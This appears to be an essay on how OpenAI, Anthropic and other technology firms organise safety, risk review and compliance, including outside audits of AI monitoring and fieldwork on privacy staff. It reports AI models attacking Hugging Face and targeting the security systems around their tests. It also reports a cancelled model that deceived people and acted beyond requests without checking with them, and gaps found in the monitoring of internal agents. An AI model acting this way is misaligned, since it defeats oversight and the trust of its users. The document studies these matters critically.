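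Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle particular risks, such as biology or cyberattacks. They disagree about whether these people still make up a Preparedness team. Whether anyone sees all the risks together and can object to a launch matters more than what the team is called.

There is a good argument for dividing risk work among teams. According to TNW, a central risk team can file warnings from staff without acting on them. The people who write the assessments may also have little contact with the people who understand the model. A cybersecurity specialist who works with the engineers training a model might hear on Monday that it has started probing the limits of its test environment. A separate risk team might learn this from a report two weeks later, or not at all.

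A former employee described OpenAI's safety procedures in 2025 as very siloed. If that was accurate, putting research and safety under one leader could help, but dividing the work by subject might create new silos. For example, if a model were slightly below the thresholds for dangerous cyber ability and self-improvement, two specialists could each report an acceptable result without anyone asking what the model could do with both abilities.

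OpenAI's critics worry about who can say no after the reorganisation. The cybersecurity specialist may know exactly what is wrong with the model, but her managers are now also responsible for getting research done, and the critics fear this makes her warnings easier to suppress. Chen expected the reorganisation to improve information, and both views could be right.

An organisation chart can't settle this, but the company's decisions over the next few weeks help.

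### The Astra slowdown

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

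On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
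| August 7 | Paused Astra work that lacked stronger security | Astra's results in cybersecurity tests |
| August 18 | Said its largest planned training run remained on hold | It wanted more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| August 28 | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra, with limited access to its strongest cyber abilities | It judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough |
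| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in safety tests |

The first pause is weak evidence that reports inform decisions, because OpenAI's models had attacked another company and almost any management would have stopped to fix the problem, whatever its assessors had written. The pause on August 7 is better evidence because Astra had nothing to do with the attack. Staff tested the model and reached a worrying conclusion, and the company restricted its own work within about a day. The finding also affected the release. OpenAI said on September 1 that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and launch while it strengthened the safeguards.

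The delay was fairly short, with only 27 days between the first warning and the release. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it said the security changes had caused "great cost and delays" to research. Both claims come from the company itself, but they suggest that the slowdown was more than publicity, which OpenAI could have got with less disruption. They also weigh against the sceptical view that it had always intended to launch in early September and lost little by announcing a slowdown.

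OpenAI had reasons both to pause and to keep going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough to carry on. OpenAI could therefore have lost customers by pausing just before its listing. But a pause could also have reassured investors and officials who had recently read about the Hugging Face attack. Meyer and Rowan would point to this wish to reassure. A pause made partly for reputation can still stop the same dangerous work as a sincere one.

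One of OpenAI's new rules ties findings to decisions more tightly than a report does. When the company's monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams together. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work, whereas in most launch decisions someone has to persuade busy executives to stop. Alerting researchers brings in people who understand the experiment, and the time limit makes it harder for anyone to argue until the problem has passed. The rule depends on staff following it, since OpenAI says only that it expects them to pause.

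OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they targeted the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best stayed within its limits.

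These results were probably useful to the people deciding on the launch, though a simulated test can miss problems that appear in ordinary use. The public had little chance to question them. OpenAI published its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient two days before the release and promised the full system card for launch day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on September 3, called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

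### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October. It was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Jain told reporters that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

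This is the clearest case so far of an AI company's safety findings changing a launch decision. OpenAI had set a launch month for the model and expected it to be a big improvement. It launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it would presumably have launched this one too if the tests had gone well.

The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" makes the case stronger. A terrible result would have been hard to ignore, but a company that badly wanted to launch could often find a reason to pass a model that narrowly failed. It would help to know whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results, who first recommended cancelling, and whether anyone argued for launching with more safeguards.

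The company also had a commercial reason to cancel, because customers do not want a model that lies to them or opens their applications without permission. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how the company would handle a model that is pleasant to use but might help a terrorist build a weapon. Launching that model could please customers and harm other people, so an assessor's objection would have to overcome a larger conflict of interest.

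The cancellation counts against the more pessimistic reading of the reorganisation. A safety organisation under a vice-president of research and safety had found a problem, and its head publicly explained why the company would not launch, so the reorganisation had not made objections impossible. However, outsiders hear about successful objections much more often than about those that a manager talks someone out of. They also can't tell whether OpenAI would have acted the same way without the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face attack.

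In August, TNW had proposed its own test, which was whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. The result was somewhere in between, as The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation first and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. The news may have leaked shortly before an announcement, so the order is weak evidence of why OpenAI cancelled.

The episode also shows why assessors need to test each new version. On September 1 OpenAI praised Astra for staying within its limits, and 27 days later it explained that the next version did not. Someone who relied on the first version's good results would have approved the second.

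### What David Robinson said

On October 3, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

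Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes Robinson as the former leader of transparency work on the safety team. He was in charge of OpenAI's launch safety reports and worked on that team, not in a separate compliance department that received summaries from the researchers. His complaint is therefore harder to attribute to a separation between compliance and research.

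Robinson's essay is mostly about care and speed. He argued that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which guarantees occasional failures that get bigger as AI becomes more capable. He wanted companies to plan slowly and build in several layers of protection, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

Robinson also complained that during his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe, or of helping the financial system grow without collapsing. This claim is easier to check than one about culture, because OpenAI could name such people if it employed them. However, a large company might have some whom Robinson never met.

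*OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices." He wrote that he might have stayed to push for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were too busy to consider big changes, let alone make them. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported his conclusion that stronger incentives for safety would have to come partly from outside.

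Reuters and Bot Mutiny cover at some length the views of David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead who was responsible for 12 safety reports, on speed, care and expertise. Neither quotes him on whether a report ever delayed or altered a launch. A week after the essay, he repeated to NPR that the culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). These accounts are therefore not testimony that OpenAI produced its safety reports only for appearances.

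His criticism can be true even if a company acts on its reports. Suppose testers report that a model gives away dangerous information, and engineers fix it before the launch. The testers then have to start on the next model, so nobody spends a month working out which dangers the tests overlook, and the reports still miss too much. Merging or separating teams would not help such a company much unless it also gave them more time.

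Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. He said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." He also listed improvements under way, including better security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that catches problems earlier in training.

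The events of August and September support Pusateri on the pauses. But his statement, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, doesn't address the complaint about missing expertise. A willingness to hold models back also doesn't answer Robinson's main argument, that the company's way of working produces failures, because a company that stops quickly after noticing a danger can still be too rushed to notice most dangers.

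Robinson's account deserves some weight because he saw many launches up close and knew how staff spent their time, which no published framework records. But it is one person's account, and people who resign in protest are likely to be unhappier than those who stay. He also hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also quit and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". A second resignation makes it less likely that Robinson was simply a difficult employee, but we can't infer from two resignations what most of their colleagues think.

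Employees who stay may keep quiet because they own equity, hope for promotion or fear being accused of leaking. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between that and Robinson's departure. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, other researchers may have become more careful about whom they talk to. Silence from current staff is therefore poor evidence that they are satisfied.

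Testimony would be more useful if it described particular decisions. Robinson could help a regulator a great deal by identifying one launch, the worst finding in the draft report on it, and what executives did after reading that report. The company could then respond with its own records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can see evidence that a former employee may not be able to reveal. Anthropic has several times invited METR to review its risk reports. In October 2025 METR read an unredacted pilot report about sabotage by Anthropic's models and agreed with the company's assessment. METR also praised Anthropic for giving it more access than reviewers usually got and for being open about what the public version left out.

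METR was more critical a year later. On October 20, 2026, it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but it thought so for different reasons.

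It believed the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. It had less faith in the safeguards and in the training meant to make the models behave well, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

The disagreement over why the model is safe matters for decisions about the next one. If the model is safe because it behaves well, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do much damage, the argument gets weaker with each improvement in capability. An executive who read only that risk was low would not know that this conclusion might not hold for the next model.

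METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and an assessment clears 95% of the safe models. If it also clears 80% of the misaligned ones, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% only to about 8.6%. If it clears just 10% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.2%. Executives would learn little from the first report, even if it reached the same reassuring conclusion as the second.

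Rae and Alexander call this problem probative blindness. METR could raise it because its staff understand the tests and don't work for Anthropic.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since details of what monitors miss could help someone evade monitoring. But the redacted report alone would have given the public too favourable an impression. METR corrected this without publishing the examples, by saying that they had made its view of the monitoring less favourable. Other reviewers could do the same when a company withholds something important.

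Anthropic deserves some credit for letting in a reviewer that was free to publish such criticism, which suggests it wanted more than reassurance. But the invitation does not show that Anthropic's executives used the review. METR published it about three months after the judgement it examined, nearly as long as the usual gap between major models. The review's influence will be easier to judge when Anthropic publishes later risk reports. Anthropic could include better tests for misalignment in them, or acknowledge more openly that the argument rests on limited capabilities.

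### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

At OpenAI, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had deep access for three weeks to the system the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they found several gaps in the system as it stood on July 21. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs.

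That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier monitoring had focused especially on internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs. The two accounts may refer to different monitors, runs or dates. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement would probably have assumed that the company was already monitoring the training runs it considered most dangerous. Outsiders with access to the monitoring system can check whether such statements are accurate.

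OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol models. The testers may have prompted this change, but the Hugging Face attack was also a strong reason to make it. METR published its findings in October, after OpenAI had announced the change. The delay was sensible because it gave OpenAI time to fix the security weaknesses in the report, but the public had no way of knowing in July that they existed.

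### Reviewers with desks inside the company

The findings of a three-week review depend on what the company is doing during those weeks and what the reviewers think to ask for. In autumn 2026, both companies agreed to keep reviewers for longer.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

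OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could weaken the usual trade-off between independence and access. A reviewer who can read internal messages and talk to engineers is more likely to hear about a worrying result while executives are still deciding what to do. She can ask about it informally, long before she publishes anything. METR still employs her, so Anthropic's head of research cannot cut her pay.

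The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, and the bank cannot remove them over a report it dislikes. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A reviewer that hopes to keep its access may soften a criticism without being asked, and the company may never have to use its power over redactions. Working beside people every day can also make it harder to embarrass them, which is the problem critics have long seen in the second line of the Three Lines Model.

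Under OpenAI's arrangement, four assessors with narrow assignments could together examine a lot of technology but learn little about how executives use the results. For example, an organisation that has agreed to study a model's internal workings may do so very well without ever seeing the minutes of a launch meeting. OpenAI could avoid this by including one launch decision, from start to finish, in at least one assessor's scope.

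The right to request delays matters most just before a launch. If an assessor finds a serious problem and publishes it a month after the release, customers will already be using the model. The assessor might still influence OpenAI by sharing the finding privately beforehand, but outsiders could not verify this unless the published review included the dates. Reviewers could routinely state when they first raised each concern and what the company did next. This would reveal no company secrets and would show fairly directly whether the reviewers' work informed the company's decisions.

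### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of these reviews need a way to compare a three-week visit with the work of six people who have badges and email accounts. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he resigned in 2024, helped develop one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can have in an audit's findings.

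The scale runs from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous auditing that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI companies and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They want auditors to examine the models a company uses internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as its released products.

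The scale would help with a recurring problem in METR's work. METR can agree with a company because it has verified the evidence, or because it has no particular reason to doubt what the company told it, and either may appear in a headline as "independent reviewers agree". With a stated level, readers would know roughly how hard it would have been for the company to mislead the reviewers.

A high assurance level would require access that companies have so far given only voluntarily, and continuous checking would be expensive. A high level could also be mistaken for a safety rating. A company might earn the highest level by giving auditors all the access they asked for, and the auditors might still report with great confidence that its models were dangerous and its executives had ignored warnings.

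## Interviews and fieldwork with compliance and ethics staff in technology companies

Technology companies have employed privacy staff for much longer than AI safety staff, and researchers have been studying how companies handle privacy since the early 1990s. Their interviews cover far more companies than the testimony from OpenAI and the reviews of Anthropic, but few took place at companies that build frontier AI.

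At first there was little compliance work to study. The management scholar H. Jeff Smith looked at seven US companies for a book published in 1994. Few of them paid any attention to privacy and some disregarded their own policies, as Waldman recounts in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Privacy rarely came up when the companies decided on new technology.

### Privacy officers with rank and staff

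About fifteen years later, for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the profession had named as leaders. These officers treated the law as a minimum. They talked about keeping customers' trust and keeping up with their expectations, and some called themselves "stewards" of the data.

The officers also described how to get a company to act on privacy. The most successful reported to the board and had influence with the chief executive. Most said that senior executives in the business units, not the privacy office, were mainly responsible for privacy there. Some companies placed trained privacy staff in those units, where they could spot a problem early enough to change a product's design. A privacy officer in such a company has some independence because of her rank, and has access to the business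 units through her colleagues there.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They wrote in *The Modern Privacy Function* that they had conducted almost 100 interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals. They also told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had spoken to engineers and others at the officers' firms.

According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, whose privacy laws are very different but were both fairly ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, tended to keep compliance separate from everyday work. Perhaps companies ask privacy officers what to do when the law is vague, and use them mainly to check that colleagues have followed the rules when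 it is detailed. The book compares only five countries, which differ in many other ways, so we can't be confident of this explanation.

### Engineers who barely knew the privacy staff

For *Designing Without Privacy*, the legal scholar and sociologist Ari Waldman interviewed US engineers, other technologists, and lawyers who write privacy notices. He also observed product development. Few of the engineers could remember meeting a lawyer or privacy specialist one-to-one to discuss their work. Many thought privacy meant encryption, or telling users what the company did with their data.

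Waldman thinks this helps explain products such as the first version of Pokémon Go. Players who signed in with a Google account gave the game full access to it, including their email, without seeing the usual notice about permissions. The developers called this an error. A privacy specialist on the design team might have caught it before launch, but a privacy policy written at headquarters would have helped only if somebody had applied it to the sign-in screen.

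*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, lawyers, privacy professionals and sellers of compliance software, including a series that ran for 20 months, and on industry conferences that Waldman attended between 2017 and 2019. In-house lawyers and privacy staff at three major US technology companies said they often used checklists. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Three interviewees had the impression that the privacy team did not want to get in the way.

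Several privacy professionals also told him that companies tended to worry about the wrong risks. European law requires a company to assess the risk to the people whose data it holds, but a deputy general counsel said that many of the programmes he had seen focused on risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and having to testify before Congress. Such an assessment can influence a decision but do little for users. For example, the company might reword a consent form and collect the same data as before.

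Waldman sees this as symbolic compliance, the kind Edelman described in employment law. He accepts that many companies take their privacy programmes seriously and that many privacy professionals fight hard for users. A critic of his view, quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), called it "a false conclusion" that privacy assessments aren't working. Interviews can't easily settle the disagreement, because an engineer may not know that an assessment changed a product before it reached her.

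Waldman's 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on 125 interviews over four years. In a Jotwell review, Paul Ohm describes it as a respectful correction of Bamberger and Mulligan's more optimistic conclusions. The book describes an "access trap", in which privacy staff choose their objections carefully because they fear that colleagues will stop inviting them to meetings if they raise too many. They may know about every product and still say little about most of them. A separate reporting line might not help, because the product team can stop inviting them even if it has no say over their pay.

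### Why the two accounts differ

The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed and the engineers Waldman interviewed could have been describing the same company from different positions within it. A chief privacy officer who has lunch with the chief executive every week may sincerely believe that she has a lot of influence, while an engineer several levels below her may know only that a form has to be complete before launch.

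The choice of interviewees probably explains part of the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for leaders, and Waldman counts only nine leading privacy professionals in their original group. Less successful officers might have been more negative. Executives also have a reason to make their departments sound effective, and a former engineer has less to lose by complaining.

The dates of the interviews also matter, because between the first American interviews and Waldman's, the European Union introduced its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a market developed for software that generates compliance records. The privacy profession also grew much larger. When Waldman searched LinkedIn in December 2018, 47,164 people listed a privacy job in middle or upper management. Most of them cannot have had as much influence as the few leaders Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed.

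For AI companies, the most important difference may be whether privacy staff work close to product design. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed recommended putting privacy staff in the business units, and Waldman lists siloed organisation among the reasons that privacy norms fail to reach engineers. The two sides therefore largely agree about what works but disagree about how common it is. However, companies that embed privacy staff may already care more about privacy, in which case moving the staff in an indifferent company would achieve little.

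They disagree more seriously about vague laws. Bamberger and Mulligan think ambiguity gives privacy officers room to do more than the minimum, while Waldman thinks it lets companies decide that the minimum is enough. Both could be right if the effect depends on who interprets the law. A vague law would then help users where the privacy officer is powerful and harm them where she is weak. Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at getting engineers to take privacy seriously, so outside pressure may be one way for privacy officers to gain power.

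A better study would follow particular products. Researchers could ask the chief privacy officer, the reviewer and the engineers about the same launch and compare their answers with the product's design before and after the review.

### Ethics and responsible-AI staff

From about 2018, technology companies began hiring people to deal with harms from AI such as discrimination. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed some of the staff responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that these staff had to work within the industry's existing beliefs, such as that technical problems have technical solutions and that the market will reward good behaviour. Some companies told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" and did not ask them to look for harmful bias.

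Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations and found that most acted mainly in response to outside pressure. Two years later Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, reported that ethics work was hindered because companies prioritised product launches, rewarded what they could measure, and reorganised often, which broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Staff who raised concerns did so at their own risk. A company that keeps reorganising its safety teams, as OpenAI has, may also lose information when these relationships break up, even if nobody intends to weaken the teams.

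These interviews took place before most companies had formal programmes for responsible AI, and practices have since improved in some ways. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies mostly found a few motivated individuals improvising. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

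One study in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Still, more than 120 of the review's 161 studies report that companies give this work too little support compared with building and launching AI. Staff often had to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, which left time for only shallow checks. Many feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

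Deng and colleagues also report that engineers often could not explain test results to compliance staff, who in turn struggled to turn policies into instructions engineers could follow. A compliance officer who can open every file may therefore have less access than she appears to. Suppose a model does well on three of four fairness measures. She can copy all four results into her report, but she needs an engineer to tell her that the fourth is the one that matters for this product.

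Engineers don't always understand the fairness measures they use. In one 2023 study that Deng and colleagues discuss, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some of the results to argue that their model was fair. A separate compliance team that received only those results would pass on the mistake. Putting compliance staff beside the engineers would help only if at least one of them understood the measures.

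Practitioners told researchers that regulation was a good way to win support from managers, especially in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. So compliance staff can help safety researchers get time and money, even if they contribute little to the research. A company that kept the two groups apart would lose some of that help.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has its own responsible-AI programme, which is a reason for some caution about the finding of progress. The affiliation is less of a concern for the finding that companies underfund the work, because that finding is not flattering to Microsoft or its competitors.

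### Watching engineers fill in the forms

People in interviews may describe what they are supposed to do, so it is useful to watch them at work. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. They also interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.)

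The governance team had put a lot of effort into templates, training and step-by-step instructions, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the eight project meetings the researchers attended. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessments afterwards, and did so only because it wanted to show clients that it had complied.

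Those late assessments were performative because they described decisions the team had already made. Clients could not have known this from reading them. The governance team was sincere, so the organisation did not set up its process for show, but the data scientists did not believe that the process had anything to do with their models.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change that by using a language model to write short stories about how a practitioner's own product might cause serious and unexpected harm. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee gets trapped. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read blander ones, and identified more kinds of harm.

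That suggests the forms failed partly because they were too general. A compliance officer who knows the product could ask about the lift, but one who works from a standard template would probably ask whether the team had "considered fairness" and accept a yes. However, the experiment measured only how people thought during a single exercise, not whether they later changed a product or whether the stories would still work after repeated use.

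Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied people closer to the safety work at AI companies. They interviewed 17 people in China who carry out or manage red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) or do closely related work. Some worked inside technology companies, while others were contractors or university researchers. The interviewees described organisations that resisted the work or were slow to change, and that failed to see some risks to vulnerable users until after release.

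Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. A red team that starts just before launch may find a serious problem when only small fixes are still possible. This is mostly a matter of timing rather than independence, since a company could bring in an independent outside team early or its own researchers late.

### Safety officers in laboratories

The strongest case for keeping compliance staff close to researchers comes from laboratories that handle chemicals, radiation and biological material. In *Governing the Gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) studied how a US research university implemented a new environmental, health and safety system. Like AI researchers, the scientists valued their independence and knew far more about their experiments than the people enforcing the rules.

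Huising and Silbey start from the view that no laboratory follows every rule perfectly. The safety staff who coped best with this spent time with the scientists, asked open questions, pieced together accounts from different people, and worked out solutions that kept the laboratory close to what the rules required. They neither insisted on perfect compliance nor settled for good paperwork. Huising and Silbey call this approach "relational regulation".

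A laboratory safety officer who keeps finding waste bottles without labels could record a violation each month or email everyone the rule again. If she visits while people are working, she may learn that the labels are in a different room and that the students are wearing wet gloves. Moving the labels could solve the problem. Similarly, a compliance officer at an AI company who sits with the testers might discover that they keep skipping a required test because it takes three days of computing time that nobody has reserved for them.

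Good relationships with scientists helped the officers find out what was going on and persuade the scientists to change. These relationships also gave the officers discretion over which departures from the rules to tolerate, and someone outside the laboratory would find it hard to tell a sensible compromise from a favour to a friend. A second person who does not know the scientists could check a sample of the compromises.

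The comparison with AI has limits. An unlabelled bottle is easy to see, and safety officers have decades of experience with what goes wrong when people mix chemicals. A compliance officer who watches a test for deceptive behaviour may understand how the researchers run it but not know whether it works. University scientists also have less money at stake in next month's experiment than an AI company has in a launch, so informal persuasion may work better on them.

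### Meta's privacy programme

Meta has run a privacy programme under a detailed government order since 2020, which makes it possible to trace the programme's history. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Facebook also hired four prominent privacy advocates who had criticised it. In his review of Waldman's book, Ohm argues that the four did not have much success in changing the company's direction.

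In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The settlement included a new order, which a federal court approved in April 2020. It required Facebook to set up a privacy committee of independent directors and to appoint compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it, and its chief executive and compliance officers had to certify regularly that it was obeying the order.

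The FTC also changed the rules for the outside assessor, who examines the programme every two years. Under older orders, assessors could rely heavily on what managers told them. Waldman describes a 2012 assessment in which the assessor cited Google's own answers as evidence that the company had a process for identifying privacy risks. The new order required Facebook's assessor to gather facts and run tests independently, rather than rely mainly on management's statements, and to report to the board's privacy committee every quarter.

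On paper, this gives the assessor strong independence and access. The FTC acted on the assessor's findings in May 2023, when it cited several gaps and weaknesses in the programme and proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that they had been fixed. Meta called the proposal "a political stunt" and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading privacy programme.

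Meta has fought the change in court. Its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. An assessor can therefore find a serious problem fairly quickly, but it can then take years to settle who has the power to act on it.

NPR reported in May 2025, citing company documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its internal risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers generally had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, receive an almost instant decision with a list of requirements, and confirm that it had met them before launching.

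Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complicated issues. NPR reported that the documents also covered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated reviews had made compliance more consistent and reliable.

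A reasonable argument for automation is that reviewers who spend most of their day approving minor changes, such as the colour of a button, have less time to review a feature that tracks teenagers' locations. Software will also apply the same rule every time, whereas a reviewer might relax it to avoid annoying a product manager.

But the software relies mainly on the product team's answers. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes in a quarter and automates 900 of the reviews. If the answers hide a serious problem in 1% of those, nine such problems reach users without human review. Tired reviewers checking all 1,000 might have missed some too. Meta could find out which system misses more by having experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of the automated approvals, and the outside assessor could check the results.

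The automation also removes the conversations that Huising and Silbey found useful. A human reviewer can ask an engineer why a feature needs people's locations and notice that she is unsure. With a yes-or-no questionnaire, an engineer in a hurry soon learns which answer leads to fewer requirements.

A New Mexico jury has since found that Meta wilfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy and other subjects, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The other subjects included an outside investigation of app developers that the company set up after Cambridge Analytica. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. In October 2026, Olaizola Rosenblat called for a stronger federal body to oversee products such as Meta's AI agent in *After a $25 Billion Deception Ruling, Why Trust Meta*.

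The New Mexico findings concern public statements, so they do not show whether the internal reviews changed any products. Meta's reviewers might have been careful even if its spokespeople misled the public.

### The shortage of evidence from frontier AI companies

Almost none of this fieldwork covers the people who write system cards and risk reports. Frontier AI companies are few and secretive, and an employee who describes a launch meeting may be easy to identify. Their staff do sometimes give interviews, however. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with current and former research scientists at frontier companies, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked mainly whether AI will automate AI research, but they also asked about deployment decisions.

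| Study | Whom the researchers interviewed or observed | Main weakness as evidence about frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mulligan and Bamberger | Almost 100 privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals in five countries | Concerns privacy, and looked for leading officers |
| Waldman's book, as reviewed in Jotwell | Engineers and privacy professionals, in 125 interviews | Concerns privacy, where the law is older and more detailed |
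| Nahar and colleagues | Governance staff and data scientists at one organisation | Researchers could not record meetings or see informal conversations |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 people in or close to red teaming in China | More than half had less than a year's experience |
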